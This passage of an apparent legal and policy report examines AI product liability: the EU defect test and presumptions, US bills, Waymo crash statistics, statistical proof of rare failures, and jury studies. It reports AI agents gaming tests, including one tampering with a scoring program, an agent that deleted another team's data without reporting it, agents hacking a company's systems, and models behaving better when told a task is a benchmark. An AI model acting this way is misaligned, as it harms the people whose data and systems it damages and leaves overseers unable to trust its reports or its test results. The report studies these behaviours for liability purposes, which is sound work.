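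The four advocacy groups that sued in November chose neither theory. They accuse Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX of violating California's unfair competition law, and they want an injunction, a court order to change what the companies do. They argue that the companies know they cannot reliably control their systems. If so, better precautions would not be enough, and the only safe course might be to stop. The companies could respond by showing that particular safeguards would have contained particular incidents, but this would help anyone who later sued them for negligently omitting those safeguards.

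Iowa's attorney general has included a separate count about OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents, according to Bernard and Hendrix, which could produce an early ruling on harm from models that nobody sold. The gap in products liability for unsold models will matter less as companies release their agents. OpenAI began rolling out Dots, a system of autonomous agents in ChatGPT, on October 1, 2026. If one of those agents broke into a company's computers while working for a customer, OpenAI could no longer argue that it had never distributed the agent, though it could still argue that the agent was a service rather than a product.

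## Statutes and draft rules that define a defective AI system

U.S. judges are deciding case by case whether a chatbot is a product, but the European Union has settled that question by statute. Its *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) counts software as a product and makes manufacturers liable for damage from defective products without proof of fault. It replaces a 1985 directive and covers products that reach the EU market, or that a business first uses there, after December 8, 2026.

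The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) sets out what member states' own laws must provide and mostly forbids them to be stricter or more lenient. Its recitals, a numbered introduction that guides courts, name AI systems as a kind of software and treat their providers as manufacturers. This applies whether the program is on the user's device or the developer runs it in the cloud, so OpenAI's argument that ChatGPT is a service would be much weaker in Europe.

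### The safety that people are entitled to expect

Under the EU Product Liability Directive, a product is defective if it "does not provide the safety that a person is entitled to expect", or the safety that EU or national law requires. This resembles the American consumer-expectations test, but the recitals direct courts to what the public at large may expect. Any injured person can sue, and if a child is harmed by a medicine after a parent asked a chatbot about it, the court does not have to determine what the child expected of the chatbot.

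Courts must consider all the circumstances, including:

- how the manufacturer presents the product, with its labels and instructions
- how people can be expected to use it
- the effect of any ability to keep learning after release
- when the product left the manufacturer's control
- safety regulations and recalls
- the needs of the people for whom the manufacturer intends it
- any failure to prevent damage, if that is the product's whole purpose

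The list does not include the cost of a safer design, and the injured person does not have to propose such a design. But the list is not exhaustive, so a court could still consider cost.

A vague warning gives the developer little protection. According to the recitals, a warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe, and a manufacturer cannot avoid liability by listing every conceivable side effect. A statement that a chatbot can make mistakes still counts as part of how the developer presents the product. But it would not excuse all 20 injuries in the dosing example, although it might if informed expectations were the only test.

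The factor about learning applies most clearly to a system that keeps training after release. The recital behind it is broader, stating that a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behavior should remain liable for the harm that behavior causes. A developer could therefore hardly defend itself by saying that nobody could have predicted a particular answer.

Under the directive, a better product or a later update also does not by itself make an older product defective. A patient cannot win merely by showing that a rival's model gives the right dose. But a product remains under the manufacturer's control while the manufacturer can still update it, and courts then judge the product as of the time that control ends. A developer that hosts its own model keeps control as long as the service is running, so the model has to meet people's expectations as they rise.

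### The five patients whom the checking model would not protect

No court has yet applied the new test to an AI error. English cases under the 1985 directive, which defined a defect in almost the same way, suggest two different approaches.

In *A v National Blood Authority* (2001), patients had caught hepatitis C from transfusions. The blood service knew some donations carried the virus, but for part of the period it had no test to identify them. The judge held that the infected bags were defective because the public was entitled to expect clean blood, and he refused to consider whether anyone could have avoided the infections. In *Wilkes v DePuy* (2016), a case about a hip implant that broke, another judge disagreed and thought the ease of avoiding a risk could be relevant.

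Infected blood closely resembles a statistically inevitable error, because the supplier knew how often units were infected but not which ones. If courts follow the earlier case, the developer also pays for the five remaining injuries, but it still has a reason to install the checking model. If they follow the later case, the five patients probably lose, because the further measure is not worth its cost.

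Each bag of blood was a separate product, whereas the product here is the whole dosing system, so a court could reasonably decide that the public is entitled to expect a very low rate of serious errors but not perfection. The five patients therefore have a weaker case than the people who received infected blood, though a stronger one than they would have under the American risk-utility test.

The factor about products meant to prevent damage could help them, since the checking model's only purpose is to block wrong doses. If courts treated its failures as decisive, they would impose Geistfeld's perfection tax. However, the example in the recitals is a smoke alarm, which people buy only to prevent damage. The checking model is one part of a larger product, and its failure is only one of many circumstances.

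Manufacturers also have a defense, often called the development risk defense, if they prove that the state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect while the product was under their control. The standard is the most advanced accessible knowledge, not what the company knew. The defense will seldom help the dosing developer, which can measure its error rate, because it covers risks that nobody could discover, not known risks that cost too much to remove. The judge in the blood case rejected the defense for a similar reason. The defense would be more useful if a model developed a dangerous tendency that no available test could reveal.

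Member states may drop the defense in some circumstances. *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* (Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues, 2025) lists nine countries that have chosen to keep it, including Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden, some with exceptions for certain industries. Finland has never had the defense and does not plan to add it.

A developer's best argument may be that a wrong answer is not a product, because the recitals exclude information, such as the content of an e-book. In a 2021 case against the publisher Krone, the EU's Court of Justice held that an Austrian newspaper was not a defective product even though it had mistakenly told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes. The patient's case also involves a dosing error, but a chatbot produces its answer by running, whereas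 the newspaper only printed what someone had written. The recitals give the damage that software can cause "through its execution" as a reason for covering it. That favors the patient, although courts will have to decide where to draw the line between information and software.

### Evidence and presumptions

The injured person still has to prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused it, but the directive makes this easier. Once she has presented enough evidence to make her claim plausible, the court can order the developer to disclose the evidence it has, within limits that protect trade secrets. According to the recitals, this can include documents that the developer has to compile for the purpose. If the developer does not comply, the court presumes that the product was defective.

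The court also presumes a defect if the product did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of damage, or if an "obvious malfunction" in ordinary use caused the damage. The recitals' example is a glass bottle that explodes. An AI system that recommends a tenfold overdose of a common painkiller might meet the malfunction test, while one that recommends a slightly wrong dose for a patient with failing kidneys probably would not.

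Another rule could help that second patient. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure, she need only show that a defect is likely, or that it is a likely cause of her injury. Under the recitals, machine learning is one source of such difficulty, and she does not have to explain how the AI system works. This rule addresses much of the concern about opacity that American scholars raise against negligence.

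The developer can rebut each of these presumptions. Suppose a court holds that the dosing system is defective without its checking model. If the defect typically causes such injuries, the court presumes causation for all 20 patients. The developer could then run the 20 stored answers through a checking model and show that the model would have missed five of them. The developer would pay $15 million with good records and $20 million without them, so the rule gives it a reason to keep records. If the checking model were weaker and caught only eight of the 20 errors, it would be less clear that the injuries are "typical" of the defect.

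In *Benavides*, the driver's carelessness reduced what Tesla owed the victims. Under the directive, a third party's fault cannot reduce what the manufacturer owes, though the victim's own fault can. If a parent ignores a notice to check the dose and a child is hurt, the developer owes the child the full $1 million, though national law may let the developer recover part of that from the parent. Contract terms also cannot limit the manufacturer's liability to victims.

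### How far the member states have got

The member states had until December 9, 2026, to change their laws, and many were going to miss the deadline. In late summer, Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) listed three that had finished (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania), twelve with draft laws, seven that had taken first steps and five with no known progress. Germany's parliament later passed a new law on October 8, and the government published it on October 27, as Januschewsky (2026) reports in *Neue Produkthaftung*. In Austria, the justice ministry's draft had still not become a government bill on December 4.

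In Sweden, a parliamentary committee backed the new law on November 19, according to Sveriges riksdag's *Civilutskottet säger ja till en ny produktansvarslag* (2026). A vote was planned for the following week, and the law was due to take effect on January 1, 2027. The delays matter because people generally cannot enforce a directive directly against a private company. A patient in a late country would have to rely on that country's older law, which judges must interpret in line with the directive as far as the law's wording allows.

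The new national laws will differ. Reed Smith notes that Finland and Sweden have proposed less demanding wording than "excessive difficulties", which might let more patients use the presumption. The directive does not clearly permit this change, so courts may have to decide whether it is allowed.

Products that reached the market before the deadline stay under the old rules. This exception may not last long for AI, because the directive treats a substantially modified product as a new one, and its recitals include changes made through software updates or continuous learning among such modifications.

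### Losses that the directive does not cover

Only people, not companies, can claim compensation under the directive. It covers death, physical injury, medically recognized psychological harm, damage to property that is not purely for professional use, and the loss of private data. It does not cover purely financial loss, so a user who pays a penalty because of wrong tax advice cannot recover the money under it.

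It also would not have helped the company that OpenAI's agents hacked in July 2026. But it covers more unsold models than American products liability does, because a manufacturer can be someone who develops a product for its own use, and the law can apply once the product is first used commercially in the EU. A developer that used an unreleased model as a sales agent in France could be liable for an injury the model caused. A test on servers in California would probably not count as use in the EU.

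The AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022, would have filled part of the gap by making fault-based claims over AI easier to prove, including claims by companies. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of a campaign to simplify EU law. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes an October debate in which Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for a new liability act. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, wants it to cover testing and development. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish center-right member, replied that the EU already has a full rulebook in its AI Act.

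The AI Act lets regulators demand information from developers and fine them, but a fine does not compensate a company whose systems an AI agent has damaged. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, an AI governance nonprofit, says in Jahangir's *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (2026) that several members of Parliament see this as a gap in protection for people and businesses. They are right about businesses, which for now must rely on each country's ordinary negligence law. Whether a new act would close the gap depends on its wording, since one limited to products on the market would also miss harm during testing.

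### American bills and laws

No American statute goes as far as the directive. The main measures differ in whom they make liable and how they define a defect.

| Measure | Defendant | Test of defect | Burden of proof | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act | Developer, and sometimes the company that deploys the system | Defective design, poor warnings, broken warranty or unreasonable danger | Claimant | Bill in Congress |
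| New Jersey A5607 | Chatbot provider | Product liability law | Normally the claimant | Before an Assembly committee |
| *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* | Developer, distributors and deployers | The state's existing tests, plus listed factors | Mostly the claimant | Model text for states |
| California AB 316 | Anyone who developed, modified or used the AI | None | Unchanged | In force |

Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. The bill would classify AI systems as products and let injured people, state attorneys general and the federal government sue developers. A company that deploys someone else's system would be liable mainly if it substantially modified or deliberately misused it. The bill will lapse unless Congress passes it by early January 2027.

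The claim for an unreasonably dangerous product resembles section 402A and would help the five remaining patients most. A court would still have to decide whether an error that was not worth preventing makes a system unreasonably dangerous. One objection to the bill is that it defines AI broadly enough to cover much ordinary software, and another is that it would add a federal claim to the state claims that courts have only begun to work out. But a single national rule that AI is a product would end the most expensive preliminary dispute in these cases.

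New Jersey's bill concerns only chatbots. Legislators introduced it on October 5, 2026, and one committee approved it two weeks later, according to a National Law Review summary reproduced in *New Jersey Bill Would Treat AI Chatbots as Products*, by the privacy organization EPIC. The bill sets rules on content and privacy and expressly allows people to bring product liability claims over chatbots. Its supporters trace it to a model bill by EPIC and two consumer groups.

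The summary's headline describes the bill as imposing strict liability, but that does not necessarily mean liability for every error. Under New Jersey's existing statute, a manufacturer is generally not liable for a product's design if there was no practical and feasible alternative. If that defense applies to chatbots, the dosing developer could argue that the further measure is not practical. Without the defense, a provider might refuse to answer medical questions, leaving some people to rely on a less accurate adviser.

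The most detailed proposal is the Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*, a model bill published in July 2026 that any state could adopt. It would treat the developer of a "frontier" model as its manufacturer and hold everyone in the supply chain whose conduct contributed to the harm liable for all of it. A developer could avoid liability by proving that someone else had altered the model in an unforeseeable way that caused the harm. Ordinary fine-tuning would not count as such an alteration.

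The bill keeps each state's existing definitions of a defect and adds factors for courts to consider. These include whether a person could realistically have stopped the model in time, how well the developer protected the model's weights, and how thoroughly and independently it tested the model before release. The factors would address Ramakrishnan's complaint that design-defect law does not readily account for a week of careless testing. They also make the inquiry much more like a negligence inquiry. A developer would have to keep records of its tests and incidents for six years, and a court could assume that any records it could not produce were unfavorable.

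For a residual error, the result would depend on the state. In a state that requires a reasonable alternative design, the five patients would probably still lose. But the bill also provides that harmful outputs "shall be treated as the product of the model", whether or not anyone foresaw them. This seems meant to stop developers from arguing, as in *Garcia*, that the output is only information. A plaintiff might read it more broadly, to make each answer a product in its own right, and legislators who do not intend that reading should say so in the bill. Under that reading, a wrong dose would resemble a manufacturing defect, such as a cracked bottle, and the developer would be strictly liable for it.

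The bill's scope is also open to criticism because its definition of a frontier model might cover many fairly ordinary chatbots. A model qualifies if it can perform tasks in at least two areas, such as language and planning, and could cause death or serious injury without meaningful human control. The bill sets a threshold for computing power, but a developer can qualify without reaching it. A small company that contributed to the harm could also have to pay the whole judgment if the developer were insolvent.

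California's AB 316, in force since January 1, 2026, does much less. It bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from defending a lawsuit by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. It expressly preserves other defenses, including arguments about causation and foreseeability. The dosing developer could still argue that it had taken every reasonable precaution, so AB 316 would not help the five patients in a negligence case. Courts would probably have rejected the barred defense anyway. A more practical problem is that "the model acted on its own" and "nobody could have foreseen this" can describe the same event, and the law bars only the first argument.

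In the autumn of 2026, after the summer's hacking incidents, several senators from both parties proposed a tougher approach. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports that they want makers and users of advanced models to face civil and criminal liability for misuse of the systems. The senators argue that this would give companies more reason to prevent attacks by rogue agents. Their proposal addresses a different problem from wrong doses. Serious crimes usually require proof of a guilty state of mind, which is missing when a developer has taken reasonable care. Dropping that requirement would put users who had little control over an agent's actions at risk of criminal liability.

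### The American Law Institute's Principles

American courts may also get guidance from the American Law Institute's Principles on AI liability, which will have no legal force. The Institute's *ALI Launches Principles of the Law, Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence* (2024) says the project covers only physical harm because defamation, privacy and copyright raise separate questions, which the Institute is addressing in other projects. The Institute may later expand the project to more kinds of AI harm, but for now its scope is narrower than that of the EU directive, which also covers psychological harm and lost data.

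The Institute may address Principles to courts when an area has little established law, although courts are not their main audience. A judge could then adopt or ignore the Principles' definition of a defect, whereas national legislatures must adopt the directive's definition.

The American Law Institute still lists its *Principles of the Law, Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence* as a current project and gives drafts only to members and participants. It says the participants include judges, plaintiffs' lawyers, and staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The companies know the most about possible precautions but also have the most to gain from a lenient standard. The two scholars leading the project, Geistfeld and Ramakrishnan, may disagree less about the five remaining patients than about other cases, since neither would automatically make a developer pay for an error that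 it had adequately warned about and could not reasonably have prevented.

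## What crash records and model tests show about failure rates

Several proposed tests require a court to know how often an AI system fails. Geistfeld's standard for automated vehicles depends on a fleet's crash rate, and Diamantis's depends on injuries per mile or per question. Even a jury applying the risk-utility test needs some idea of how many injuries a precaution would prevent. Driverless taxis are the easiest AI systems to judge this way, because federal rules require operators to report crashes and one operator, Waymo, also publishes its mileage.

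### Waymo's comparison with human drivers

By June 2026, Waymo's taxis had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo compares their crashes, regardless of fault, with those that human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. It reports 82% fewer crashes that injured anyone and 95% fewer that caused a serious injury or death (about 3 instead of 58).

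| Type of crash in which someone was hurt | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% |
| One vehicle running into the back of another | 169 | 88 | 48% |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 97% |
| Two vehicles side by side | 68 | 12 | 82% |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| Motorcycle | 43 | 8 | 82% |

Waymo built the human baseline from state police records and estimates of miles driven. It counted only passenger vehicles in the counties where it operates, left out freeways, and gave more weight to the neighborhoods where its taxis drive most. By this method, human drivers are involved in 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix, so a national average would be misleading in both cities.

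Federal researchers estimate that 32% of injury crashes are not reported to police, so Waymo raised its estimate of the injury crash rate for human drivers to account for them. Without that adjustment, Waymo's rate would still be about 74% lower than the human rate.

Counting human crashes instead of crashed vehicles is a simpler mistake that could distort the result more. When two human drivers collide, there is one crash but two crashed vehicles. Waymo counts each of its vehicles that crashes, so the human figure has to count vehicles too. In 2022 the United States had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles, involving 3.3 vehicles. A lawyer who compared a fleet's rate with 1.9 instead of 3.3 would make the fleet look about 1.7 times as dangerous as it should.

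### What outside researchers found and dispute

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a nonprofit funded by insurers, made its own comparison of driverless Waymo taxis and human drivers for 2021 to 2024. In *Rise of the machines* (2026), Eric Teoh and colleagues found that the taxis were involved in 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile. The taxis ran into the back of another vehicle 91% less often, and other vehicles ran into them 40% less often.

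Operators must report even minor scrapes that a human driver would never mention to the police, so the researchers had to choose which crashes to count. According to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, they judged about 22% of 736 crashes likely to be police-reportable. Of these, 64 involved driverless Waymo taxis, which had driven about 50 million miles. Smart Cities Dive gives the resulting rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers.

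The results varied by city. Collision Repair Mag reports that Waymo's rate was 76% lower in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco, where Waymo's own figures show 90% fewer injury crashes. The two studies cover different years and count different things, and Streetsblog USA (2026) suggests that inconsistent judgments about what is police-reportable may explain IIHS's low figure for San Francisco. In Austin, Waymo's rate was 4% higher, but its taxis had driven only about 555,000 miles there. The average human rate over that distance would produce about two crashes, so one crash more or less would have changed the result substantially.

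*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) raises two objections that matter more. One is that about half of the driverless taxis that crash are empty, which leaves fewer people to hurt. Among the more serious crashes, someone was injured in 28% of those involving a driverless car and 66% of those involving human drivers. The first figure rose to 44% when Jang counted only occupied driverless cars, so empty cars account for about 42% of the gap. Empty cars make crashes less harmful but don't change how often the cars crash. Waymo has a good reply. Airbags inflate whether or not anyone is in the car, and crashes in which an airbag inflated also fell by 82%.

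The other objection is that the operators write the crash descriptions. Jang had a language model classify the crashes from those descriptions and checked the results against other fields in the reports. In 26 crashes, the recorded points of contact showed that the automated car had hit the other vehicle, but the model identified only 7 of them. The descriptions also often left out police involvement. IIHS's researchers relied on the same descriptions, so they may have missed some police-reportable crashes. Jang's results still favor the automated cars. In the more serious rear-end collisions, driverless cars were in front about eight times as often as they were behind, while human drivers are in each position equally often.

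A court deciding liability also wants to know who was responsible, which Waymo does not report because it considers fault a legal question. Insurance claims are a closer measure of responsibility. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarizes a study of 25.3 million miles in which Waymo had 88% fewer claims for property damage and 92% fewer for bodily injury than human drivers. Compared with drivers of recent car models, the reductions were 86% and 90%. Waymo worked on that study with the insurer Swiss Re. *IIHS Says Waymo Data Point to Lower Crash Rates in Limited Deployments* (Washington, 2026) reports that other insurers are more cautious. Their trade association, NAMIC, wants credible data on causation, repair costs, and the frequency and severity of losses before its members price automated miles differently.

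None of these disputes comes close to reversing the result for ordinary injury crashes. An 82% reduction easily meets Geistfeld's standard of twice the human level of safety, although he wanted the proof before sale and Waymo obtained it by putting the taxis on the road. It is less clear how Waymo compares with *careful* drivers. Streetsblog USA complains that human drivers are far too low a standard. Waymo has compared its software with a model of a sober driver who is watching the hazard, but it can't turn that into a crash rate because nobody records how many miles such drivers cover. A court that adopted Britain's "careful and competent" driver as its benchmark would have the same problem. Waymo says its comparison isn't meant to establish a reasonable level of safety.

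Only Waymo had published enough mileage for IIHS to calculate a rate. The study also counted 50 police-reportable crashes involving Cruise and 10 involving Zoox, but no one outside those companies could tell whether those counts were high or low for the distance driven. In a lawsuit, a judge could order a company to disclose its mileage.

### The rule of three

Deaths are much harder to compare than injuries because they are so rare. Suppose a system fails with probability p in each of n independent trials. The chance that it never fails is

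$$(1-p)^n \approx e^{-np}$$

This chance drops to 5% when np is about 3, because the natural logarithm of 20 is roughly 3. The 95% limit on the failure rate is therefore about 3/n, a result statisticians call the rule of three.

Between 1.1 and 1.4 people have died per 100 million miles on American roads since 2014, according to *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026). At a rate of 1.2, a fleet would need to drive about 250 million miles without a death to show that it is at least as safe as human drivers, and 500 million to show that it is twice as safe. A single death would raise the first figure to about 395 million miles.

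A safe fleet could easily fail this test. A fleet three times as safe as human drivers would still average one death in 250 million miles, with only a 37% chance of having none over that distance. A court that required statistical proof at that point would reject most such fleets.

Waymo's taxis have driven more than 250 million miles, but the company says this is still too few to judge deaths separately, so it counts them together with serious injuries. The national death rate would also be a poor baseline for taxis that drive mostly on city streets. Waymo changed its software many times over those miles. Strictly speaking, each new version starts with no driving record, but Waymo pools the miles from all versions because separate samples would be too small to show anything.

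Courts can partly get around this by looking at less serious events. Many fatal crashes are more severe versions of crashes that only inflate an airbag, so a fleet with far fewer airbag crashes probably also has fewer deaths. The inference fails if the system has a dangerous flaw that never causes minor accidents. In the dosing example, a flaw that sends the same wrong dose to many hospitals at once might not cause smaller errors first.

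Ruling out very rare failures of general-purpose AI would take an unmanageable number of tests. If people fear that a model will do something disastrous once in a billion tasks, the developer would need 3 billion tasks without such a failure to show that the rate is lower. Checking each task for one minute would take a person 50 million hours, or about 25,000 years of full-time work. A million tests without such a failure would rule out only rates above three in a million, which is 3,000 times the feared rate. Yet if customers gave the model a billion tasks a day, a failure at the feared rate would happen about once a day.

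Even these figures are optimistic, because the rule assumes that the trials are independent and resemble future use. A developer who tests a billion similar requests learns little about an unusual one, and criminals search for the requests that make a model fail.

At least one failure has usually occurred by the time anyone sues, but a single failure is too little to estimate the rate precisely. If a model fails once in 2 billion tasks, the true rate could plausibly be from one in 80 billion to one in 360 million. A dispute over whether the risk was large enough to justify an expensive safeguard might then depend on who has the burden of proof, which would be the developer under *Barker* and the victim under section 2(b) of the Third Restatement.

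### How widely rival models differ

Tests can measure more common failures well enough to compare models. In December 2026, the AI security startup Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which publishes results on 17 benchmarks. One measures how often an AI agent cheats on ordinary tasks, for example by tampering with the program that scores its work. Each agent faces 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats every variant five times, according to Faisal's *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (2026). In one run, an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store deleted 9,100 megabytes that another team was using and did not report it.

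| Model | Developer | Share of runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceX | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The figures for Claude and Grok come from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report on the results. Other tests show smaller gaps. When attackers tried to get help with chemical weapons, a single attempt succeeded 1.4% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% against Gemini 4 Neon.

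A plaintiff whose files were deleted by an agent would want to use this table to prove that a safer design was feasible. How much it proves depends first on whether the test measures the kind of failure that harmed her. Cheating rates are relevant to deleted files but almost irrelevant to medicine doses. The difference in rates must also be too large to be due to chance. With only 25 scenarios, the difference between 0.8% and 1.1% may be due to chance, but the difference between 0.8% and 50.9% clearly is not.

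The safer model also has to be a real substitute, with a similar price and abilities. An agent that gives up on every difficult task will never cheat on one, so a court should compare both how often each model cheats and how many tasks it completes honestly.

The comparison is most persuasive when both models come from the same developer. Gray Swan lists Gemini 4 Hydrogen and Gemini 4 Neon six days apart in November 2026, and Hydrogen cheated more than twice as often. Google could hardly argue that it did not know how to build a model that cheats less than Hydrogen, though it might show that Neon costs more to run or is too slow for some uses. The rate for Gemini 3.8 Flash is weaker evidence, because the methods behind the Gemini 4 models may not have existed when Google released Flash.

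A rival's low rate shows that a better result is possible, but not how to achieve it. A court that requires a specific alternative design may want to know what OpenAI did differently, and OpenAI has no reason to tell a competitor's victims. The table is easier to use against a company that chose which model to run in its own business. If the company picked an agent that cheats in half of all runs when an equally useful one at a similar price cheats in 1%, its customers could argue that the choice was careless without explaining how either model works.

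Large gaps between models could also help prove causation. If Hydrogen had cheated only as often as Neon, about 57% of its failures would not have happened. A court that accepts statistical proof could then find that the better design would more likely than not have prevented a particular failure.

### Why test results may not match ordinary use

A model that cheats in 8% of Gray Swan's runs may cheat at a different rate in its real work. Testers tend to choose situations in which models are likely to go wrong, because they learn little from a test that every model passes. This choice exaggerates how often models fail in ordinary use, but the tests can also miss failures in situations that no tester thought of.

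Developers also release new models faster than courts decide cases. Gray Swan lists five new models from OpenAI and Google between November 10 and 18, 2026. By the time a case reaches trial, the version that injured the plaintiff may no longer be available, and a test of its successor could show a very different failure rate. The plaintiff would need the developer to have kept the old weights, or at least the results of tests on them.

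Unlike tests, user reports describe real events, but nobody knows how many tasks they came from. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don’t do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 reports of AI agents misbehaving and rates 121 of them as severe. According to the site, nobody has verified the reports, and a language model sorted them into categories. If the reports came from a billion tasks, severe failures would be very rare, but if they came from 100,000, more than one task in a thousand would have failed severely. Developers could supply the number of tasks. OpenAI acknowledges that outside evaluators generally cannot see evidence from real use, because users' conversations are private.

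Another difficulty is that a model may recognize a test and behave differently. On December 2, 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. In an informal experiment described in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting shortcut, which it took in 34% of runs. When the instructions began with a line stating that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behavior, it took the shortcut in only 7%. The same line reduced the previous version's rate only from 57% to 53%. The post describes these results as very tentative, and they concern a single task.

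A larger study found that tests can make models look worse than they are. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models responded to warnings and restrictions in safety tests with how they responded to similar situations in real use at OpenAI. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being tested made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for improved its results, and giving it a false purpose made them worse. A court therefore cannot correct a test result by assuming that models behave better when they are being tested.

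OpenAI has tried to avoid these problems by testing new models on old conversations. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took real ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed, cut each one off after a user message, and had an unreleased model write the next reply. Another model then checked the replies for 20 kinds of misbehavior. After release, the researchers repeated the check on the new model's real conversations. The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026.

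The predicted rates were generally within a factor of two to five of the real ones. The worst prediction was for a form of cheating that OpenAI calls "calculator hacking". The researchers expected 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and found 35.2, about 21 times as many. They attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated and real environments, which better engineering might remove. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was no more accurate overall than assuming each rate would match the previous model's, though it was usually better when a rate changed substantially.

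Predictions of this quality are useful for deciding what to fix before release, but they are often too imprecise for the legal tests. In the dosing example, the AI system injures 0.2 people per million questions and human advisers injure 0.5, so the comparison would reverse if the system's true rate were three times as high. The checking model is worth its $11 million cost if it prevents more than 11 injuries a year. A developer that predicted it would prevent 15 and was wrong by a factor of two might prevent 7 or 30.

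The simulation can show that a developer knew about a problem, which matters in negligence. A developer that finds dosing errors in replayed conversations cannot later call them unforeseeable. But Williams and colleagues set their threshold for detecting a new kind of misbehavior at about 3 cases per 100,000, and the dosing system without its checking model injures someone once in 5 million answers, which is far below that threshold. A developer can count wrong doses in a simulation, but to estimate injuries it would also need to know how many patients follow the advice and what happens to them. That evidence is in medical records, which the developer normally cannot see.

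## Experiments on how people judge errors by machines

A developer with an excellent safety record can still lose a jury trial. Jurors often decide whether a product fell short of ordinary expectations or whether a company took reasonable care, and they may judge a machine's error differently from the same error by a person. Researchers study this with vignettes, short invented accounts of an accident. They give people versions that differ in one detail, such as whether a human or a computer was driving, and compare their judgments. Most of these experiments concern cars or medical software, and the few on chatbots and agents are recent and small.

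### Whether people demand more of machines than of humans

Rachlinski and Wistrich (2022) gave vignettes to 967 trial judges and found that even they treated self-driving cars more severely than human-driven ones. In one study, the car and a pedestrian shared the blame for an accident. The judges assigned the car 52% of the fault on average if it was driving itself and 43% if a person was driving, according to the researchers' summary on The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog. In a second study, the pedestrian was blameless, so the judges only had to set damages. For the same injury, they awarded an average of $340,000 against the self-driving car and $243,000 against the human-driven one.

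The small difference in fault could determine whether the pedestrian is compensated, because many states deny compensation to anyone who bears more than half of the blame. Two-thirds of the judges put at least half of the fault on the self-driving car, compared with half of the judges for the human-driven car. In states with this rule, the pedestrian would be more likely to receive compensation merely because a computer was driving.

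Lay people show a similar tendency. The Society for Risk Analysis' *People Blame a Vehicle's Automated System More Than Its Driver* summarizes a 2021 study in which people assigned more blame and higher compensation when the automation caused a crash than when the driver did. *How safe is safe enough?* (Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan, 2021) suggests one reason. In three studies with 4,566 participants, people wanted a self-driving car to be safer than a human driver, and those who thought most highly of their own driving wanted the most safety. They also tended to overrate their driving. Someone who believes she is twice as safe as the average driver will see no benefit in a car that is also twice as safe, although that car would meet Geistfeld's standard.

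How much more people demand of machines could change the result of a risk-utility test. *Death by automation* (Huang, Van Cranenburgh and Chorus, 2020) describes a 2017 survey in which respondents gave deaths from software bugs in automated cars about four times the weight of deaths from conventional cars. The further measure in the dosing example costs $12 million and prevents four injuries. If jurors weighed injuries from wrong doses as the respondents weighed deaths from software bugs, those four injuries would count as $16 million of harm instead of $4 million, and a design without the measure would be defective. If jurors instead added the judges' 40%, the injuries would count as $5.6 million and the design would pass. The fourfold figure is a weak guide to what a jury would do because it comes from people choosing between hypothetical options. Nothing in the test justifies valuing an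 injury more highly because software caused it.

When a person and a machine share control, people often judge the person more harshly. *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (2018) describes vignettes in which both the driver and the automated system failed to prevent a death, and participants consistently blamed the machine less than the driver. In *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes* (2022), a study of 250 people, participants blamed drivers even for crashes the drivers could not reasonably have avoided, and referred to the vehicle's manual. Most participants had seldom or never driven a partially automated car. *Not in Control, but Liable?* (Zhai, Wang and Liu, 2024) reports seven experiments with 2,668 participants, in which people held users of driverless vehicles more responsible for accidents than taxi passengers, though neither group was driving.

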